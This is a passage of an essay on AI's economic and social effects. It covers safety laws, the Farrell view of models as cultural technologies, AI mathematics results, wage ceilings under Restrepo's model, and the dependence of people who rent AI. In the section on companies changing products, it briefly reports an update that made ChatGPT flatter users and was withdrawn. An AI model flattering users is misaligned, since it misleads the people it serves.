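The three state laws deal with safety. California's defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That definition does not cover a fall in hiring of young programmers, however large, or prices that shut poorer people out of the best models. The law also includes a plan for CalCompute, a public computing centre that would give researchers cheaper access to the machines AI needs if the state funds it, and this is the closest the law comes to addressing who benefits from AI.

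Britain's early factory laws were similar. They regulated children's hours and dangerous machines but not ownership or wages. They had little effect until Parliament appointed inspectors, which suggests that the Illinois audits may matter more than the published frameworks. Parliament took until 1909 to propose taxing the rich at higher rates to pay for old-age pensions, and by then working men made up a large part of the electorate.

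The Manchester Compact goes further on control than the state laws because it would commit governments to keeping people in charge of AI. That bears on the worry Kulveit and colleagues raise. "Beneficial use" could also cover who gains. But the commitment doesn't specify which people must be in charge, so a government could keep it while a few officials and company directors made all the decisions.

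## Where AI differs from a pen or an engine

A pen needs someone to write with it, and a steam engine needed people to feed the fire and find uses for the power. AI may need far less of this help. If so, it can take over thinking, which is the work people moved into as engines took over lifting and hauling. Another difference is that most people who use AI rent it from a few companies, whereas a reader keeps the skill of reading and a miller could own an engine.

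### AI as a library and a market

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) group language models with writing, print, markets and government offices, which all help people use what other people know. On this view, it is a mistake to compare AI with a worker at all. Someone who asks a chatbot to improve a job application gets help from thousands of earlier applicants whose letters went into the training data, and from the people whom AI companies paid to rate the model's answers.

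Market prices spread knowledge in a summary that leaves out most of the detail. A baker who sees the price of flour go up uses less flour, without needing to know that a harvest failed. But a price can leave out something important, as the price of coal leaves out the damage from burning it unless a government taxes that damage. Farrell and colleagues see a language model as the same kind of summary, compressed from a large part of what people have written. Unlike earlier summaries, a language model lets anyone rework its contents in ordinary language, for example by asking for a difficult argument in simple words.

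Farrell and colleagues base their argument on the difference between passing on knowledge and finding it out. People and other animals notice that the world has changed, revise their beliefs when the evidence goes against them, and come up with new goals. Language models, they argue, only produce likely text and have no concept of true and false, which is why they make things up. In their view, people take chatbots for minds out of an old habit of telling stories about characters who do not exist, and larger models would not change this. They accept that a future machine might have the missing abilities, since brains do, but in early 2025 they thought all existing systems were very far from having them.

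### Two results in number theory

Mathematics is a good test of this argument, because a proof has to be both new and correct. In August 2026 Anthropic announced a result on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. The hypothesis is that certain zeros of the Riemann zeta function all lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6 percent of them, and an unreleased version of Claude raised the figure to 67.2 percent.

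Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the whole hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas and none worked. When Sumner asked it to try again, it spent a day and a half directing about 60 other AI agents. They tested ideas against known zeros, refereed each other's arguments, looked for counterexamples and downloaded 54 papers to check whether anyone had already found the result. Sumner mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going".

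In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis itself, which the company had not expected Claude's method to lead to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that forecasters on the website Metaculus had expected a solution in the 2040s as of July, and around 2035 just before the proof. The communities that maintain Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, verified the proof.

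Such systems now do more than produce likely text. Claude dropped hundreds of ideas because they failed and kept one that passed its tests, so it was revising its beliefs in response to evidence. It helped that Claude was working in a field where a computer can check the answer.

Farrell and colleagues were right that the material came from existing human work. The August result combines the work of several groups of mathematicians since 2000, and the November proof builds on a much older argument by Sergei Stepanov. Farrell and colleagues had even suggested that models might find unnoticed connections between bodies of work. But human mathematicians also combine earlier work, so doing this does not make AI any less like a researcher.

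The two cases differ in how much the person contributed. Alpöge says that he steered Claude to a promising starting point, where two quite different ideas could be combined, and that Claude then went far beyond him. Sumner didn't know enough mathematics to steer it. Claude was more like a tool for Alpöge and more like an employee for Sumner.

### Who picks the question

Sumner and Alpöge both gave Claude a problem that mathematicians had considered important for more than a century. Fortune (2026) reports that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard thinks understanding comes down to knowing what to ask, and that this might keep people involved in mathematics. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT saw the August result as a sign that AI can do interesting research and is not limited to problems "that are fed into it". Sutherland has a point, since Claude noticed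 that a failed attempt on one problem had solved part of another, and offered to write it up.

AI is now very good at choosing experiments when somebody else chooses the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight problems in AI research. The models decided which experiments to run and a separate program wrote the code, so their coding skill did not affect the result. Sherburn scored each model by how much computing it needed to match the best attempt from a pool of 24 human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37), and each run cost about a thirtieth as much.

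Models do less well at deciding what is worth studying. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60 percent of the pairs. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the researchers themselves would agree on about 77 percent.

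Biology laboratories fall in between, because the goal is usually clear but the next step is not. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave AI agents the records leading up to 20 real laboratory decisions. The agents interpreted the earlier experiments well, but the best of them met only about 41 percent of the criteria for the next step.

The last two of these tests score models on how well they agree with people, so a model that thought of a better experiment than the one the laboratory ran would lose marks. Reilly and colleagues also reworked any task that proved too easy, which keeps scores low. One-sentence hints showed that the agents already had the knowledge they needed.

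On this evidence, people still set most of the goals, as Farrell and colleagues said they would, but AI can increasingly find things out for itself. The historical part of their argument depends on neither point. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi compare AI with the grading of grain in nineteenth-century Chicago. Traders sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers did not have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners then mixed just enough good grain into poor grain to reach a higher-priced grade. Farmers felt cheated but had trouble explaining how, because the system looked technical. People who lose out to AI systems may have the same trouble, whether the AI is a tool or a worker.

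Farrell and Shalizi also note that officials often have to weigh goals that can't be measured on a common scale. During the Second World War, for example, an American agency had to divide production between the armed forces and civilians. No computer can check such a decision the way it checks a proof, so AI's success in mathematics is a poor guide to how well it would govern.

### What happened to the horses

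What employers pay workers depends on what AI can do and what it costs, whether or not it has a mind. Unlike horses, most people who lost work to engines could offer employers more than muscle, because they could plan, talk to customers or learn to read.

Railways at first created more work for horses, because passengers and goods had to get to and from the station. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew from about 4 million in 1840 to more than 21 million in 1900, and peaked at about 26 million in the 1910s. Cars, trucks and tractors then replaced them, and by 1960 only about 3 million were left.

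The economist Wassily Leontief suggested in 1983 that, as machines took over mental work, they could replace human workers just as engines had replaced horses. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), Gregory Clark explained the horses' decline in terms of wages. A horse would always have been worth using at some wage, but once engines were cheap, that wage no longer covered the horse's feed, so owners stopped breeding them.

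In a 2015 article, Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee asked whether machines would replace human workers as engines replaced horses, and gave some reasons why they might not. People often want to deal with other people, and unlike horses they can own machines and vote for a share of the income from them. The point about preference is partly supported by the fact that Americans now keep more than 6 million horses, mainly because they enjoy riding and racing them.

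### A ceiling on pay

Clark's point about horses can be written as a limit on any wage. If an AI can do an hour's work as well as a person, using *k* units of computing that cost *p* each, then no employer has a reason to pay more than the AI would cost:

wage ≤ *p* × *k*

If an AI agent uses 2 million tokens to do what a paralegal does in an hour, and tokens cost $5 per million, the ceiling on the paralegal's wage for that work is $10 an hour. If the token price fell by 40 percent a year, as in Zhu's index, the ceiling would be $2.16 after three years and 78 cents after five, too little to live on in a rich country.

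The ceiling applies only if the AI's work is as good as a person's. If a lawyer has to spend $15 worth of time checking each hour of the AI's work, the ceiling goes up to $25. The ceiling also applies only if AI can do the whole job. If one essential task still needs a person, pay can go up instead.

Take a surveyor who spends an hour inspecting each house and an hour writing the report, and charges $100. In an eight-hour day the surveyor does four houses and earns $400, or $50 an hour. Now an AI writes each report for $10, but inspecting a house still takes a person. The surveyor can inspect eight houses a day, and what happens to pay depends on what customers are willing to pay for twice as many inspections:

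| | Before AI | Price stays at $100 | Price falls to $60 | Price falls to $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houses a day | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Income | $400 | $800 | $480 | $400 |
| Cost of AI | $0 | $80 | $80 | $80 |
| Pay per hour | $50 | $90 | $50 | $40 |

At $50 a house, customers spend the same in total as before, and some of that money now goes to the AI company. The surveyor gains only if customers spend more on inspections altogether. They might do so if AI makes other things cheaper and leaves them with more money.

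Something similar has happened to musicians. In the 1960s the economists William Baumol and William Bowen pointed out that a string quartet still took as many players and as many minutes to perform as it did in Beethoven's time. Musicians' pay had gone up anyway, because orchestras had to compete with employers whose workers had become more productive.

A surveyor's higher pay would last only as long as inspections needed a person. If a robot learned to inspect a house in an hour using $25 worth of computing, a surveyor earning $90 an hour could charge no more than $25 for the same inspection.

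### Restrepo's economy without bottlenecks

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, applies this ceiling to a whole economy in which AI can do every kind of work, given enough computing. Restrepo has sat on Anthropic's economic advisory council since May 2025. For each kind of work, he assumes:

work done = hours of human work + computing ÷ α

Here α, like *k* above, is the amount of computing that replaces one hour of human work. It covers physical work too, because robots count. Restrepo also assumes that the world keeps adding computing without limit.

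He divides work into two kinds. *Bottleneck* work produces what the economy must have more of to keep growing, such as energy, food and science. *Supplementary* work is useful, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. His examples include crafts, hospitality, court judgments and perhaps academic economics. AI eventually takes part in all the bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people cannot keep up with a growing stock of computers. Some supplementary work may stay entirely with people, but only because it pays too little to justify using computing power on it.

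If all work is bottleneck work, total output *Y* ends up following a simple formula:

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *H*)

*Q* is the world's computing, *H* is the computing it would take to replace every worker, and *A* is how much each unit of computing produces. This is the opposite of the first equation that Fang, Tao and Li proposed, in which AI multiplies what a person contributes. Here people's work is simply added to the machines'. Suppose *A* is 1 and *H* is 100:

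| Computing | Total output | Total wages | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

Wages stay the same while output grows fiftyfold, and the rest of the income goes to whoever owns the computers. If AI does scientific research as well, output grows faster than computing does, but Restrepo does not find explosive growth. Wages do not fall to zero in the long run, because computing always has other valuable uses, and a person who does some of the work frees computing for those uses.

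Restrepo also concludes that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. If one worker in a hundred moved to a zone without advanced AI and worked as people do today, they would produce as much as they used to. If wages elsewhere were lower than that, moving people into the zone would increase total output. No such improvement is possible in an efficient economy, so wages outside the zone must be at least as high.

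This argument fails if the zone needs something scarce that the AI industry also wants. Horses faced similar competition for land. Around 1915, roughly a quarter of American cropland grew feed for horses and mules. Tractors needed no feed, so farmers could use that land to grow crops for sale. Data centres compete with people for land and electricity. Restrepo replies that total income from wages and land would still rise, and that people own the land as well as their labour. But many people with labour to sell own no land.

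Some workers can also lose a lot of income even if total wages don't fall. If computing is scarce, AI takes over tasks gradually, as each becomes worth the cost, and workers have some time to move. If the limit is instead knowing how to automate a task, a discovery could remove a job's last human task overnight, as in the surveyor's case. Restrepo expects the second transition to be more unequal, with high pay for people whose skills AI still lacks and sudden drops in pay for others.

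The end point may be far off. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers perform about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. By those figures, the computers together match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, while the world has more than 8 billion people. The comparison is very rough, because AI may need much less computing than a brain for some tasks, as a pocket calculator does for arithmetic.

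Restrepo suggests giving everyone an income paid for by the owners of computing, or treating computing as a public resource like land. Neither would make people important to the economy again. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today, but in the economy he describes nobody would miss them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues expect citizens in that situation to lose political power as well.

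### Reasons pay might hold up

One common reply draws on David Ricardo's theory of *comparative advantage* in trade. A country that is worse at making everything can still sell the goods in which its disadvantage is smallest, because its stronger partner cannot make everything at once. The theory suggests that people will likewise always find something to do alongside AI, as long as computing is limited.

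The reply is right about jobs but less reassuring about pay. Suppose an hour on a set of chips can produce $40 worth of drug research or do an hour of bookkeeping. Using the chips for bookkeeping means giving up $40 of research, so a firm would pay a human bookkeeper up to $40 an hour, even if the electricity for the chips costs only $2. If companies build many more chips and do the most valuable research first, the next hour of computing may be worth only $10. The bookkeeper still has a job but can earn no more than $10 an hour.

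In trade theory, a partner vastly larger than the other can make both goods itself, so its costs set the prices at which the smaller one sells. Restrepo thinks AI would be the larger partner.

Another reply is that people will pay for a human being. Restrepo doubts that this preference is strong enough to matter in the most important cases. He asks whether anyone would refuse a sick child the best possible treatment because the AI giving it lacked "the human touch", and few parents would. But sometimes the human being is what people are paying for. Computers have been beating the best chess players since 1997, and people still pay to watch human tournaments. On 1 December 2026 hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear a colleague talk about the Riemann proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, although Claude could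 presumably have explained it to each of them.

The ceiling does not apply to work in which no amount of computing can replace a person. It is uncertain how many people could live on such work. Very few people earn a living by playing chess, but far more have jobs in nursing, teaching and restaurants, where the people they serve may care a good deal about whether a person serves them.

The reply with the most historical evidence is that new kinds of work keep appearing. *New Frontiers* (2024), by David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller, compared job titles listed by the US Census Bureau over eight decades. It found that about 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940, such as mental-health counsellor and wind turbine technician.

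Some of these titles are new names for old work. The bureau first listed "sommelier" in 2010, for example, long after restaurants began employing wine waiters. Autor and colleagues also found that since about 1980 automation has reduced demand for workers more strongly than before, while the inventions that create new work have not become more effective at creating it.

New work kept pay up in the past partly because each machine could do only a few things. A power loom could not learn to repair power looms, for example, so people had to do it. If an AI can learn a new job about as quickly as a person can, the ceiling on pay may apply to the new job from the start. The argument from history is therefore strong only if AI continues to lack some abilities that people have. Employment records are not yet enough to settle whether the argument holds for AI.

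### What people learn, own and rent

Nobody can take away a person's ability to read, although it can fade without practice and a government can restrict what there is to read. In 1830 North Carolina could punish anyone who taught an enslaved person to read, but it could not remove the skill from people who had already learned.

An engine was easier to lose, since a creditor could seize it. But once a miller had paid for an engine, its maker could not switch it off. Early users of Watt's engine were in a weaker position, because until his patent ran out in 1800, Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton charged many mine owners a yearly fee, typically a third of the value of the coal saved compared with an older engine. Cornish mine owners resented the fee and some stopped paying it, but even Watt could not alter an engine from a distance.

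AI companies can change their products whenever they like. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT flatter users so much that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. That August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, then brought GPT-4o back for paying customers after users who had become attached to it protested. Farrell and Shalizi point out that a company can also quickly change the instructions a model follows, which users normally cannot see.

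Business customers can lose access too. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's paid direct access to Claude on less than a week's notice. Windsurf makes a code editor, and OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, was reportedly about to buy it.

Governments can also interrupt the service. Italy's data protection authority caused ChatGPT to go offline there for about four weeks in 2023. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky first reported that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days, then recovered as people turned to tools that got around the block. In a later analysis, they found that less experienced programmers' output had briefly risen, while experienced programmers had done worse on routine tasks. The interruption did not cripple programmers in either analysis, but they relied on AI far less in 2023 than they do now.

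Price has been less of a problem so far, because the cost of a given level of performance keeps falling and customers can switch suppliers. Switching is much easier than replacing a water wheel, since every large model takes instructions in ordinary language. It gets harder once a company has connected one supplier's agents to its records and trained its staff around them. Farrell and colleagues warn that concentrated ownership could let a few companies take most of the gains, at the expense of the writers and others whose work the models were trained on.

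Electricity is the best counterexample to the worry about renting. Most people in rich countries rent it from a local monopoly and hardly think about it, and American factories that once generated their own power chose to buy it from utilities instead. But customers could rely on the utilities partly because of public control. From 1907 American states set up commissions to approve electricity prices, and utilities generally had to serve everyone in their area who could pay, a duty that sellers of AI do not have. Electricity is also a standard product. A power company cannot make lamps work differently for people it dislikes, and it does not see what they read by them.

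Private utilities still left out many people they considered unprofitable to serve. By the mid-1930s, only about one American farm in ten had electricity from a power line. The federal government then lent money to farmer-owned cooperatives, and by the mid-1950s nearly all farms were connected.

Open-weight models are a partial exception of another kind, because somebody who has downloaded one holds it much as a miller held an engine.

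| Capacity | How people hold it | Who can take it away | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing | They learn it | Nobody | Practice and something to read |
| A mill's steam engine | They own it | A creditor or a thief | Coal, parts and a mechanic |
| Electricity from the grid | They rent it under public rules | The utility, mostly for unpaid bills | A power line |
| A chatbot | They rent it under the company's terms | The company or a government | An account and an internet connection |
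| An open-weight model | They keep a copy | Hardly anyone | A computer and someone to maintain it |

A downloaded model cannot change overnight, but it also does not improve. It has no information about events after its training unless its owner connects it to newer sources, and its maker may decide not to publish the next version. How much this matters depends on the task. A model that translates letters well today will still do so in ten years, but a firm defending itself against attackers who use the newest model could not rely on an old one. Farrell and Shalizi expect power over AI to be less concentrated if small, cheap models can do much of the work of large ones, and more concentrated if the large ones keep a clear lead.

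People can also use rented AI to gain skills and knowledge they keep. A student who learns algebra from an AI tutor still knows it after the subscription ends.
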